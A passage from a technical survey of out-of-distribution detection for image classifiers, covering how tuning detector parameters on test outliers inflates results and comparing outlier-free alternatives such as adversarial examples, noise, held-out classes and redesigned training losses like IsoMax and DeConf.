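The same fits look worse at a fixed threshold. With linear weights on the features, FPR95 on ImageNet was 5.0% when the tuning data included outliers from the test source and 35.3% when it did not. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 rose from 26.2% to 79.8% without them.

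#### One constant from the validation set

Lee and Kang also chose α the usual way, on the one outlier dataset that OpenOOD designates for validation. They found essentially no inflation (−0.02 points on ImageNet and +0.01 on CIFAR-100) and conclude that choosing a single constant this way is sound.

The near-zero inflation mostly shows that different outlier datasets lead to constants that work equally well. The comparison was with a constant chosen on the other test datasets. The validation source supplies only one of the five ImageNet test sets and one of the six for CIFAR-100, so for every other test set, neither constant was chosen on data from the test source. Choosing α on each test source did inflate the result, by 0.52 points on ImageNet and 1.53 on CIFAR-100.

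The constant also brought little benefit over VarRatio. When it was chosen on the validation set, AUROC was 0.27 points higher on ImageNet and 0.10 points lower on CIFAR-100.

#### Why some fits inflate more

Lee and Kang traced most of the inflation to whether a fit can use information about which training class an outlier resembles. To test this, they fitted linear weights to an image's distances from all the classes. In one version, the distances stayed in class order, so a weight could apply to a particular class, such as "stone wall". In the other, they sorted the distances from smallest to largest, which kept the values but removed the information about which class each belonged to. Inflation on ImageNet was 8.33 points in class order and 3.11 when sorted, and on CIFAR-100 it was 16.83 and 6.83. Inflation was higher in class order on all 17 networks.

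A three-class example shows how this happens. Suppose in-distribution images have distances (1, 10, 10), (10, 1, 10) or (10, 10, 1), depending on their class. Outliers from source A have distances (4, 10, 10) because they look a little like the first class. Outliers from source B look like the third class and have distances (10, 10, 4). The average in-distribution image is at (7, 7, 7), so A's outliers differ from it by (−3, 3, 3) and B's by (3, 3, −3). A linear detector fitted to A flags images that differ from the average in A's direction. B's outliers lie partly in the opposite direction, so the detector scores them as less unusual than the average in-distribution image.

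After sorting, every in-distribution image has distances (1, 10, 10) and every outlier has (4, 10, 10). Outliers from both sources now differ from the in-distribution data by (3, 0, 0), so a detector fitted to one source also detects outliers from the other.

For linear detectors, Lee and Kang derive a formula for the effect:

inflation in d′ = ‖Δ‖ · (1 − cos θ)

Here d′ is the gap between the average in-distribution score and the average outlier score, in standard deviations. Δ is the difference between the average test outlier and the average in-distribution image, and θ is the angle between Δ and the same difference for the tuning outliers. Lengths and angles account for the spread of the data. If the standard deviation in the example is one unit in every direction, Δ has length 5.2 for source B and cos θ is −1/3, so the inflation is 6.9. After sorting, cos θ is 1 and the inflation is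 zero.

The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.975 with the measured inflation over 274 combinations of network and fit. A developer with several outlier datasets can calculate the predicted inflation from the tuning data alone. On ImageNet, cos θ averaged 0.91 for fits that could not identify classes and 0.42 for those that could.

#### Parameter count and the number of sources

The number of parameters mattered much less. Lee and Kang fitted networks with 13 to about 540,000 parameters to the same 13 summary scores. As the networks grew, inflation on ImageNet rose from 1.94 to 3.55 points, and the AUROC on held-out sources fell from 90.15% to 89.81%. With the number of parameters fixed at 13, switching from sorted to unsorted distances raised inflation from 2.27 to 11.45 points. Shafaei and colleagues found that methods with more freedom lose more. These results refine that finding,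 because what a parameter can respond to seems to matter more than how many parameters there are.

Tuning on more datasets reduces inflation. With all the class distances in their original order, inflation on ImageNet fell from 13.65 points with one tuning dataset to 8.33 with four. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 25.93 with one to 16.83 with five. In both cases, it was still falling at the largest number of datasets available.

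Lee and Kang's finding concerns one constant in a distance-based score. They did not measure how much tuning ODIN's two parameters or clipping percentiles inflates results, so a developer should repeat the check before relying on the finding for another detector.

### A layer choice that hid an effect

Choosing which layer of a network to use adds only one parameter, but it can change a study's conclusion. For example, in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts, and then tested whether detectors would flag photographs that contained them.

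The main finding is that most detectors flag such objects more easily when their colour resembles that of the lesions. For example, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector was 31.5% higher with red ink than with black ink. This is surprising because objects that resemble the lesions might seem harder to flag.

The finding depended on the layer. Anthony and colleagues tried the Mahalanobis detector at 66 places in a ResNet-18, averaging over 25 trained networks. Red ink was easier to detect than purple or black at most of them, but at some it was no easier. A researcher who tested only one of those layers would have missed the effect. Anthony and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the best layer for one kind of object was the worst for another.

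Anthony and colleagues used the test outliers to choose each method's settings separately for each kind of object, in order to report each method at its best. This suits their question of whether the effect exists across many detectors, but their AUROCs are best cases that a developer who had to choose a layer in advance might not reach. Another weakness of the ink comparison is that only 22 photographs contained red ink alone, compared with 839 that contained black ink alone.

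One part of their study did apply a quantity fitted on one source to another. They used photographs with colour charts to find five directions in the network's features that responded strongly to colour, then removed those directions before testing on ink. The gap between similar and dissimilar colours narrowed for several detectors. The fit probably carried over because the two sources shared the property that mattered, colour.

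A detector can also do well on images from one source but fail when those images are altered. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested a Mahalanobis detector on a CIFAR-10 task, with some parameters tuned on validation images from the test source. The detector had an AUROC of 99.3% on SVHN house numbers. They then searched for changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue that would make each house number look most like in-distribution data to the detector, and its AUROC fell to 48.4%. Under the same kind of search, the AUROC of a classifier trained with outlier exposure fell only from 99.7% to 95.3%. These are deliberately difficult cases, and the experiment does not separate the effect of tuning from that of the score itself, but it shows that a detector with a near-perfect result on one dataset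 can still fail on altered images from that dataset.

### Which parameters carry over

The tuned temperature has transferred well between photograph datasets, since ODIN's search gave T = 1000 for nearly all of them. The perturbation size transfers only partly, as the Wide ResNet results show. The constant α transfers well, at least between the datasets in OpenOOD.

Even a single-number parameter can be tuned badly if the tuning outliers are too unlike the test outliers. On CIFAR-10, Mondal and colleagues got almost the same AUROC from nearest-neighbour detection whether they tuned the number of neighbours, k, on Gaussian noise, adversarial examples or held-out classes. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, however, the AUROC on iNaturalist photographs was 63.8% after tuning on noise and 86.4% after tuning on adversarial examples. The changes in ranking that they found are a reason for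 caution about clipping and pruning percentiles.

Weights on summary scores had mixed results in Lee and Kang's linear fits. They still beat VarRatio by about one point on held-out ImageNet sources but fell slightly below it on CIFAR-100. Layer choice and weights on individual features carry over worst, because they let a detector rely on a property of one source, such as its colours or its resemblance to a particular training class. Temperature and α treat all classes alike, so tuning them gives a detector less scope to do this.

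A parameter that carries over between outlier sources may still not suit another network. Lee and Kang compared two ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. With the same outlier dataset, the best α was 0.0761 for one and 0.0073 for the other. Dividing each network's distances by their typical size reduced such differences for most of the networks they examined. This correction requires only training data.

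## Setting parameters without outlier data

A developer without outliers still has to set every parameter. Fixing the values in advance requires no computation. Choosing them with in-distribution images or artificial surrogates requires only the trained network, but choosing them with held-out classes can require training dozens more networks.

### Fixed defaults

A default is safest for a parameter whose effect levels off or can be switched off. The effect of ODIN's temperature T levels off at high values, so *Generalized ODIN* fixes T at 1000. Setting ε to 0 switches off ODIN's input perturbation.

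Layer weights have no such value. The equal weights in *Generalized ODIN* favour wide layers. A developer could correct this by dividing each layer's score by its standard deviation on held-out in-distribution images. But a layer that separates outliers poorly would still count as much as one that separates them well, because in-distribution data cannot show which layers do this well.

Percentiles for clipping and pruning are also hard to fix in advance, because the best ones differ so much between networks.

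### Choosing the perturbation size from in-distribution images

*Generalized ODIN* tries six perturbation sizes (0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08) and keeps the one that gives held-out in-distribution images the highest total score:

ε* = argmax_ε Σₓ S(x̃), where x̃ is the image x after a perturbation of size ε

The search needs no class labels and produces one ε for all outliers. It relies on Liang and colleagues' observation that the perturbation usually raises in-distribution scores more than outlier scores. If so, an ε that raises in-distribution scores a lot should also widen the gap between the two sets of scores.

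However, the rule does not account for the perturbation's effect on outliers. In the earlier example of two images with equal scores, the perturbation raises the log score by 3.5ε − 100ε² for the in-distribution image and by 0.5ε + 50ε² for the outlier.

| ε | Gain, in-distribution image | Gain, outlier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 0.02 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0 |
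| 0.04 | −0.020 | 0.100 | −0.120 |

The rule gives 0.02, where the in-distribution gain is largest but the gap has disappeared. *Generalized ODIN* suggests halving the selected value, because the grid is coarse and the best value may lie between two of its steps. Here, halving gives 0.01, which has the widest gap of the six values.

The same rule would not work for temperature. Lowering T always raises the maximum softmax probability, so the rule would select the lowest candidate temperature. For ReAct, it would tend to select no clipping, because clipping usually lowers the energy score.

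#### ODIN with and without outliers

*Generalized ODIN* tests a version of ODIN with T fixed at 1000 and ε chosen by the rule. It compares the results with those of Lee and colleagues, who tuned on each outlier dataset. Both papers used DenseNets. The table shows TNR@TPR95, the share of outliers rejected, so higher is better. It also includes each paper's maximum-softmax baseline.

| Training data | Outliers (resized) | Baseline, Lee and colleagues | ODIN tuned on outliers | Baseline, *Generalized ODIN* | ODIN without outliers |
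|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 58.9% | 92.4% | 47.4% | 51.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 66.6% | 96.2% | 56.3% | 59.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 17.6% | 42.6% | 22.3% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 16.7% | 41.2% | 23.7% | 64.0% |

On Tiny ImageNet, ODIN's result without outliers was 40 points lower than with them for CIFAR-10 but 17 points higher for CIFAR-100. The two papers trained their networks separately, so these differences do not measure the value of outlier data alone. Even the baseline, which has no parameters to tune, differs by 5 to 12 points between the papers.

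Differences between the networks probably explain much of the CIFAR-100 result. On a single network, parameters chosen without outliers could hardly beat parameters chosen on the test source by 17 points, unless the search on outliers had missed a much better setting. The CIFAR-10 result is also uncertain, because the 51.9% had a standard deviation of 16 points across three training runs, compared with 3.7 points for the 59.4% on CIFAR-100. Still, ODIN without outliers improved on its baseline by only 3 to 5 points on CIFAR-10, and its AUROC on Tiny ImageNet was slightly below the baseline's (90.1% against 91.5%).

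*Generalized ODIN* isolates the effect of the ε rule by reporting results for one of its redesigned classifiers, a ResNet-34, with and without the perturbation. Averaged over eight outlier sets, the perturbation raised AUROC from 94.2% to 96.2% on CIFAR-100 but left it almost unchanged on CIFAR-10, at 97.8% compared with 97.9%. The rule may therefore be more useful for classifiers with many classes, although two datasets are too few to be sure.

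### Adversarial examples

Lee and colleagues also tuned their detectors on adversarial examples. They used the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by δ in the direction that raises the classifier's loss L:

x_adv = x + δ · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here y is the image's correct label. The developer treats the original images as in-distribution data and the altered copies as outliers, then tunes the detector to separate them. For the Mahalanobis detector, the developer chooses ε and fits the layer weights by logistic regression, as with real outliers.

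The table shows TNR@TPR95 for detectors tuned on real outliers and for detectors tuned on adversarial examples. Each comparison uses the same network, so only the tuning data differs.

| Network and training data | Outliers | ODIN: real → adversarial | Mahalanobis: real → adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 92.4% → 87.1% | 95.0% → 94.9% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 96.2% → 92.9% | 97.2% → 97.2% |
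| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 42.6% → 43.2% | 86.6% → 87.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 41.2% → 42.1% | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 72.5% → 69.6% | 97.1% → 95.5% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 73.8% → 70.0% | 98.9% → 98.1% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 49.2% → 33.5% | 90.9% → 70.3% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 45.6% → 31.6% | 90.9% → 56.6% |

In the first six rows, the Mahalanobis detector did nearly as well when tuned on adversarial examples as when tuned on real outliers. With the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, however, tuning on adversarial examples lowered the share of outliers it rejected by 21 to 34 points. It still rejected more than ODIN tuned on real outliers, though not always when the outliers were SVHN house numbers.

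Equal layer weights, which *Generalized ODIN* used, did better in the difficult case. With that paper's ResNet-34, trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector rejected about 82% of the images from each of these two outlier sets. In the other cases, adversarial tuning did better by 4 to 11 points. The networks again differ between the two papers, but a developer without outliers could not know which case applied.

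Tuning ODIN on adversarial examples sometimes gave it no advantage over the maximum-softmax baseline. With a DenseNet trained on images of house numbers, the two detectors rejected exactly the same share of outliers on each of the three test sets. The search had probably chosen T = 1 and ε = 0, which would make the detectors identical.

### Gaussian noise and the choice of strength

Noise images are simpler to make because they require neither a gradient nor a label. Mondal and colleagues drew each pixel value from a Gaussian distribution with mean 128, then clipped it to the range 0 to 255. They tried standard deviations of 32, 64 and 128. Clipping affects almost no values at 32 but sets about a third of them to 0 or 255 at 128.

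Noise can be too easy to detect to be useful for tuning. In *Generalized ODIN*, the Mahalanobis detector with equal layer weights, trained on CIFAR-100, rejected every noise image but only 31.6% of cropped LSUN photographs. If several settings reject all the noise, the developer can't use it to choose between them.

Both surrogates require choosing a strength. For adversarial examples, Mondal and colleagues tried δ at 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1. They used a three-step procedure to choose between strengths.

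1. For each strength, find the detector parameters that give the highest AUROC on surrogates of that strength.
2. Make new surrogates of the same strength and measure AUROC again with those parameters.
3. Keep the parameters from the strength with the highest new AUROC.

This procedure uses no real outliers, but it may favour the surrogates that are easiest to detect. Suppose a setting tuned on strong noise reaches an AUROC of 99.9% on new strong noise, while one tuned on weak noise reaches 95% on new weak noise. The procedure keeps the first setting even if the second would detect more real outliers, because it compares AUROCs measured on different surrogates.

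### Held-out classes

Held-out training classes are real photographs that the developer already has. They are also likely to be hard to detect, because they come from the same collection as the remaining classes. Mondal and colleagues use them as follows.

1. Remove M classes at random from the training set.
2. Train a new network of the same design on the remaining classes.
3. Draw balanced tuning sets, with images from the remaining classes as in-distribution data and images from the removed classes as outliers.
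4. Repeat with N different random choices of removed classes, drawing S tuning sets for each.
5. Find the detector parameters φ with the highest average AUROC over all the networks and tuning sets:

φ_M = argmax_φ (1/(N·S)) Σᵢ Σⱼ AUROC(φ; network i, tuning set j)

6. Do this for several values of M, measure AUROC again on newly drawn tuning sets, and keep the best M.
7. Use the resulting parameters with the original network, which knows all the classes.

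Averaging makes the result less dependent on which classes are removed. The method also assumes that parameters found on the new networks suit the original one. For VRA and PLF, the points that divide small, medium and large activations are percentiles of the in-distribution activations. These percentiles can carry over even if one network's activations are generally larger than another's.

The amount of computation depends mainly on how many networks the developer trains. For CIFAR-10, Mondal and colleagues removed one to five classes, making ten random selections for each number of classes, which required 50 networks. The same calculation gives 80 networks for CIFAR-100, 12 for ImageNet-200 and 30 for each network design on ImageNet-1K. They report about 30 minutes per experiment on a workstation, but that almost certainly doesn't include training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K from scratch.

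They present tuning on noise as the only earlier attempt to do without a chosen outlier dataset, and adversarial examples as an idea from outside the outlier-detection literature. They overlook the ε rule from 2020 and the adversarial tuning that Lee and colleagues published in 2018.

#### Comparison with noise and adversarial examples

The table gives AUROC averaged over six outlier sets for each CIFAR dataset and five for ImageNet-1K. The three figures in each cell come from tuning on noise, adversarial examples and held-out classes, in that order. The CIFAR results use a ResNet-18 and the ImageNet-1K results use a ResNet-50.

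| Detector | Tuned parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 1 | 92.0 / 92.0 / 92.0% | 81.5 / 81.5 / 81.6% | 71.4 / 82.6 / 82.6% |
| ReAct | 1 | 89.3 / 89.0 / 89.8% | 76.8 / 79.2 / 80.7% | 87.2 / 85.0 / 86.6% |
| ASH | 1 | 77.9 / 81.0 / 79.8% | 79.1 / 79.2 / 79.0% | 87.6 / 88.6 / 88.4% |
| VRA | 3 | 74.5 / 89.0 / 89.8% | 68.7 / 79.1 / 80.8% | 82.3 / 83.2 / 85.2% |
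| PLF | 7 | 86.0 / 87.6 / 89.3% | 67.6 / 80.1 / 80.9% | 84.5 / 84.2 / 86.4% |

Held-out classes helped most with the flexible detectors, VRA and PLF. Compared with noise, they raised VRA's average by 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100, and PLF's by 3 and 13 points. Adversarial examples gave most of the same gain, scoring only 1 to 2 points lower than held-out classes on CIFAR.

The results were mixed for the detectors with one parameter. ASH did slightly better on all three datasets when tuned with adversarial examples, and ReAct did best with noise on ImageNet-1K. For nearest neighbours, the only large difference was on ImageNet-1K, where noise worked poorly.

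On ImageNet-1K, PLF did best with held-out classes on three of the five outlier sets, although the paper's text says all five. Noise gave better results on the other two. The largest difference was on Textures, where PLF scored 95.4% with noise and 90.3% with held-out classes, possibly because close-ups of surfaces resemble noise more than photographs of objects do. Noise also did relatively better with a smaller network, MobileNet-V2, where VRA averaged 81.0% with noise and 81.1% with held-out classes.

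#### Comparison with real outliers

Mondal and colleagues also compare tuning on held-out classes with tuning on the real outliers that OpenOOD provides for this purpose. The table shows how many points of AUROC each detector gained or lost when tuned on held-out classes instead of real outliers, first for near outliers and then for far ones.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: near / far | CIFAR-100: near / far | ImageNet-200: near / far | ImageNet-1K: near / far |
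|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | −0.1 / −0.2 | −0.3 / 0.0 | 0.0 / −1.7 | +0.4 / −0.3 |
| ReAct | +0.4 / +0.6 | −0.3 / +0.4 | +0.6 / −1.4 | +0.1 / −1.0 |
| ASH | +2.7 / +2.2 | +0.2 / −1.3 | −0.4 / −1.2 | +0.1 / −0.5 |
| VRA | −1.5 / −0.5 | −0.6 / −0.3 | +0.1 / −1.0 | −2.5 / −3.0 |
| PLF | −3.0 / −2.0 | +0.1 / −0.3 | +0.5 / −3.3 | +1.3 / −3.4 |

Most differences are small, and the paper calls the two kinds of tuning generally comparable. That description fits the one-parameter detectors better than VRA and PLF, which each lost at least 3 points on ImageNet-1K's far outliers. ASH's gains on CIFAR-10 are no larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 2.9 points for near outliers and 4.4 for far ones.

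On both ImageNet tasks, every detector lost some accuracy on far outliers, while results on near outliers were mixed. This may be because held-out classes are near outliers, so the search does not specifically select for settings that detect textures or unfamiliar kinds of scene. The real tuning outliers also had an advantage on these tasks because they share a source with one of the far test sets.

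#### How many classes to remove

Removing more classes makes the simulated outliers more varied, but it also produces a network that differs more from the original. On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, the number of classes removed hardly mattered for most detectors. Between 50 and 300 removed classes, the average AUROC varied by at most 0.6 points for nearest neighbours, ReAct, ASH and VRA.

For PLF, it varied by 2.2 points. The selection procedure chose 150 classes, which gave 86.4%, but 50 would have given 87.3%. With the MobileNet-V2, 50 was the worst choice, at 78.8%, and the procedure's choice of 300 gave 80.8%. As with noise strength, the procedure compares AUROCs from tests of different difficulty, so it may not find the best value.

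### Hiding a class instead of retraining

AUTOFOLD, introduced in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoids the cost of retraining by hiding a class from the output of the existing network. It tunes FOLD, a detector based on how sharply the log-sum-exp of the logits curves as the features change. If class i has weight vector wᵢ in the last layer and softmax probability pᵢ, the curvature is

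Σᵢ pᵢ ‖wᵢ − w̄‖², where w̄ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ

The curvature is close to zero when one class has nearly all the probability, and large when the probability is spread over classes with very different weights. Outliers tend to have higher curvature, so FOLD flags images whose curvature is high.

FOLD first divides the feature vector by its length raised to the power α, so α = 0 leaves the features unchanged and α = 1 gives every feature vector length one. No fixed default works well on every dataset. Raising α from 0 to 1 increased AUROC from 89.7% to 92.5% on CIFAR-10 but reduced it from 87.8% to 62.2% on ImageNet-200.

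AUTOFOLD chooses α with a small set of labelled in-distribution images.

1. Compute the FOLD score of each image.
2. Set the logit of the image's correct class to minus infinity, so that the class has zero probability, and compute the score again.
3. For each class, calculate the AUROC between the original and masked scores, then average over the classes.
4. Repeat for 100 values of α and keep the one with the highest average.

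Masking is meant to make the network's output uncertain, as if it had never learned the class. Whether it does depends on the other logits. If the logits are 10, 3 and 2, the correct class has almost all the probability, and masking it leaves the other two with 0.73 and 0.27, which is much less certain. If they are 10, 8 and 0, the correct class starts with 0.88, and masking it gives the second class more than 0.999, so the output looks more certain than before. Masking is therefore a poor imitation of an unknown class when the network has learned another class that closely resembles it.

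The paper compares AUTOFOLD with rows labelled "fixed α", but the researchers tuned that α for each dataset using OpenOOD's validation outliers. The comparison therefore measures what AUTOFOLD loses by not using these outliers. The table shows average AUROC over all outlier sets.

| Training data | α tuned on real outliers | AUTOFOLD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.9% | 79.8% |
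| ImageNet-200 | 88.7% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet-1K | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Average | 87.2% | 86.2% |

AUTOFOLD still averaged almost 2 points above the maximum-softmax baseline's 84.4%, and about the same as nearest neighbours tuned on real outliers. Combining FOLD with ReAct made α harder to choose. On ImageNet-1K, the combination reached 88.0% with real tuning outliers but only 83.9% with masking.

The method cannot tune detectors that depend only on the network's features, such as nearest neighbours and the Mahalanobis detector. Masking changes the logits but not the features, so the original and masked versions of an image would have the same score.

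### Unlabelled data from deployment

After deployment, a classifier receives a mixture of in-distribution inputs and outliers, and nobody knows which is which. Such a mixture can still help a developer compare settings. Let π be the unknown share of outliers and R the share of them that the detector rejects. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, the detector flags this share of the mixture:

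flagged share = 0.05 · (1 − π) + R · π

Since π is the same for every setting, the setting that flags the most inputs also rejects the most outliers. For example, if 10% of inputs are outliers, a setting that rejects 60% of them flags 10.5% of the mixture, and one that rejects 80% flags 12.5%. If only 1% are outliers, the difference shrinks to 0.2 percentage points, so the developer needs a much larger sample.

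The comparison also assumes that the in-distribution inputs have not changed since the developer set the threshold. A car classifier trained on pictures taken in sunny weather may later receive pictures of cars in snow. A detector that flags them all will look better by this measure, although the developer may want the classifier to accept them.

*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem during training. An earlier method, WOODS, trains a classifier to flag as much of the mixture as possible while limiting how many in-distribution inputs it rejects or misclassifies. The paper's method, SCONE, also requires in-distribution inputs to clear the threshold by a margin, so the detector tends to accept altered versions of known classes.

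In one experiment, the known classes were handwritten digits, and the mixture was 30% corrupted digits and 40% pictures of clothing. SCONE classified 96.5% of the corrupted digits correctly, compared with 88.1% for WOODS, and both accepted less than 0.2% of the clothing. Clothing is easy to tell from digits, so this result is little evidence of how either method handles difficult outliers.

Unlabelled data can also help estimate how well a detector works. Zhang, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection*, split the scores of an unlabelled test set into a likely in-distribution group and a likely outlier group, and measured the distance between them. They used a linear regression to convert that distance into an estimate of FPR95 or AUROC. They fitted the regression on 150 known outlier datasets and tested it on 50 others, with CIFAR-10 as training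 data.

For the maximum-softmax baseline, the root-mean-square error was 3.5 points for FPR95 and 3.6 for AUROC. This is accurate enough to warn a developer that a detector is failing, but many of the tuning choices in this section change AUROC by less than 3 points. Zhang, Deng and Zheng leave comparing many detectors on one fixed test set to future work.

None of these methods meets the outlier-free condition, because the mixtures contain real, unlabelled outliers and the regression needs a large collection of known ones. These methods are most useful to a developer who can update a detector after deployment, when the incoming data contain the kinds of outlier it has to detect.

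### Matching the option to the detector

The table suggests a starting point for each parameter.

| Parameter | Option | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of the maximum softmax | Fix T at 1000 | None |
| Perturbation size | Set ε to 0, or try the in-distribution rule if there are many classes | None, or six perturbations of each held-out image |
| Mahalanobis layer weights | Fit on adversarial examples | One gradient per held-out image, then a regression |
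| Number of neighbours; ReAct and ASH percentiles | Tune on adversarial examples | One gradient per held-out image, then a search |
| VRA and PLF parameters | Tune on held-out classes | 12 to 80 new networks in the published tests |
| FOLD's α | Mask the correct class | A search on labelled in-distribution images |

For the three detectors with one parameter, tuning on adversarial examples came within 1.6 points of tuning on held-out classes in every average for CIFAR and the ResNet-50 in Mondal and colleagues' results, so retraining is hard to justify. Fitting the layer weights is riskier, given the large losses with the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. A developer can avoid fitting them by using relative Mahalanobis distance on the last features.

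VRA and PLF gain the most from retraining, but a developer without outliers may do better with a simpler detector. In the same results, nearest neighbours had the highest average on both CIFAR datasets with each of the three surrogates. On ImageNet-1K with the ResNet-50, ASH tuned on adversarial examples reached 88.6%, compared with 86.4% for PLF after retraining. That ranking was measured on test outliers, though, and may not hold for a different network or different data.

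## Training the classifier so that less needs tuning

The methods described so far start from a finished classifier. A developer who can train or retrain the classifier can instead change its last layer and loss so that a simple score already separates outliers well. The best-known designs of this kind train on in-distribution data alone, learning one vector per class and comparing each image's features with those vectors.

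### IsoMax

An ordinary last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features. IsoMax (isotropy maximization loss), introduced in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, uses distances instead. Each class j has a prototype cⱼ, a vector of the same length as the feature vector f(x), which the network learns along with its other weights. During training, the logit of class j is

−10 · ‖f(x) − cⱼ‖

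and the loss is the usual negative log of the correct class's softmax probability. After training, the developer removes the 10 and computes the class probabilities from the bare distances:

Pⱼ(x) = exp(−‖f(x) − cⱼ‖) / Σₖ exp(−‖f(x) − cₖ‖)

The detection score is the negative entropy, Σⱼ Pⱼ log Pⱼ. It is high when a few classes hold most of the probability and low when the probability is evenly spread.

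Suppose a network has three classes, so that the entropy can be at most log 3, or 1.10.

| Image | Distances to the prototypes | With the 10: top probability, entropy | Without the 10: top probability, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 1.0, 1.4, 2.2 | 0.982, 0.09 | 0.507, 1.00 |
| Outlier | 1.5, 2.1, 2.1 | 0.995, 0.03 | 0.477, 1.05 |

Multiplying by 10 turns the in-distribution image's gap of 0.4 into 4, which is enough for a probability of 98%. Training can therefore reach a low loss while the distances stay close together. Removing the factor of 10 leaves only the small gaps, so the probabilities even out and the entropy rises almost to its maximum. It also changes the ranking in this example. The outlier had the lower entropy and so the higher score, but now the in-distribution image scores higher because its large distance from the third class counts. In the paper's experiments,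 too, the good detection results disappeared when the factor was kept at test time.

Removing the 10 is arithmetically the same as dividing the training logits by a temperature of 10. But Macêdo and Ludermir (2021) point out in *Enhanced Isotropy Maximization Loss* that a constant present during training affects all the network's weights, while a temperature chosen afterwards changes only how the last layer's outputs become a score.

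The value of 10 came from an experiment with DenseNets trained on SVHN house numbers. Average entropy was low with a constant of 1, medium with 3 and close to the maximum with 10, so there was no reason to go higher. Choosing the constant by entropy requires only in-distribution data, but the paper also plots detection results for the same constants, and these improved at each step too. On other datasets and networks, detection was roughly stable from 10 upwards. The effect of ODIN's temperature levels off in a similar way.

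The table shows TNR@TPR95, the share of outliers rejected, for DenseNets. It separates the effect of the new training from the effect of the new score.

| Training data | Outliers | Standard training, maximum softmax | Standard training, entropy | IsoMax, maximum softmax | IsoMax, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 32.2% | 33.2% | 64.5% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 55.8% | 59.8% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
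| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 64.9% | 69.5% | 88.5% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 20.6% | 24.9% | 27.5% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 19.4% | 23.7% | 42.4% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 18.8% | 24.4% | 48.9% | 63.0% |

Most of the gain comes from IsoMax training rather than the entropy score. For a CIFAR-10 classifier detecting SVHN images, the entropy score improves detection by one point on a standard network, while IsoMax training improves it by 32 points even with the old score. Classification accuracy fell from 95.4% to 95.2% on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 77.5% on CIFAR-100.

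IsoMax's weak result was on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, where it rejected 23.4% of the house numbers, slightly fewer than a standard network with the entropy score. AUROC rose from 80.1% to 88.6%, so IsoMax separated the two datasets better overall, but most house numbers still scored above the 95% threshold.

### IsoMax+

Macêdo and Ludermir trace part of the problem to the length of the feature vectors. An image with a short feature vector tends to get high-entropy probabilities, so the detector flags it whether or not it is unusual. Their newer method, IsoMax+, scales every feature vector and every prototype to length one. Two such vectors are at most 2 apart, so the network also learns a single number that multiplies all the distances. The detection score is now the distance to the nearest prototype, and a smaller distance counts as more in-distribution.

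The distance to the nearest prototype does not work as a score with the original IsoMax loss, because that loss does not bring in-distribution images closer to the prototypes than outliers. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, this score rejected an average of 0.9% of outliers under IsoMax and 94.6% under IsoMax+.

In the weak case, Macêdo and Ludermir report a large improvement. Averaged over five training runs, a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 rejected 29.6% of SVHN's house-number images with IsoMax and 78.2% with the newer loss, IsoMax+. A 110-layer ResNet rejected 20.8% and 41.0%, so it still accepted more than half of the images with IsoMax+. Macêdo and Ludermir say IsoMax+ causes no accuracy drop, by which they mean that accuracy never falls more than one percentage point below that of standard training. On CIFAR-100, the DenseNet's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 77.0%, and the ResNet's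 rose slightly.

The 10 matters less here than in IsoMax because it effectively sets the starting point of a quantity that the network then learns. Doubling it and halving the learned stretch would give the same training probabilities, and neither number affects which image is closest to a prototype.

### DeConf

DeConf (decomposed confidence) is the redesigned classifier in *Generalized ODIN*. It starts from the observation that a classifier's probabilities take for granted that the input is in-distribution. By the rule for conditional probability,

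P(class | in-distribution, x) = P(class and in-distribution | x) / P(in-distribution | x)

An outlier might have 0.09 on top and 0.1 below. Both are low, but their quotient is 0.9, which looks like a confident prediction. DeConf builds the same structure into the logits:

fᵢ(x) = hᵢ(x) / g(x)

Here hᵢ measures how well the features match class i, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that a small extra branch computes from the same features. Since g divides every logit, it acts as a temperature that the network sets separately for each input. At test time the detector ignores g and uses the largest hᵢ as the score.

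For example, suppose one image has h values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 with g = 0.1, and another has 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05 with g = 0.05. Both have logits of 8, 2 and 1 and a maximum softmax probability of 0.997, but the largest h still distinguishes them, since it is 0.8 for the first image and 0.4 for the second.

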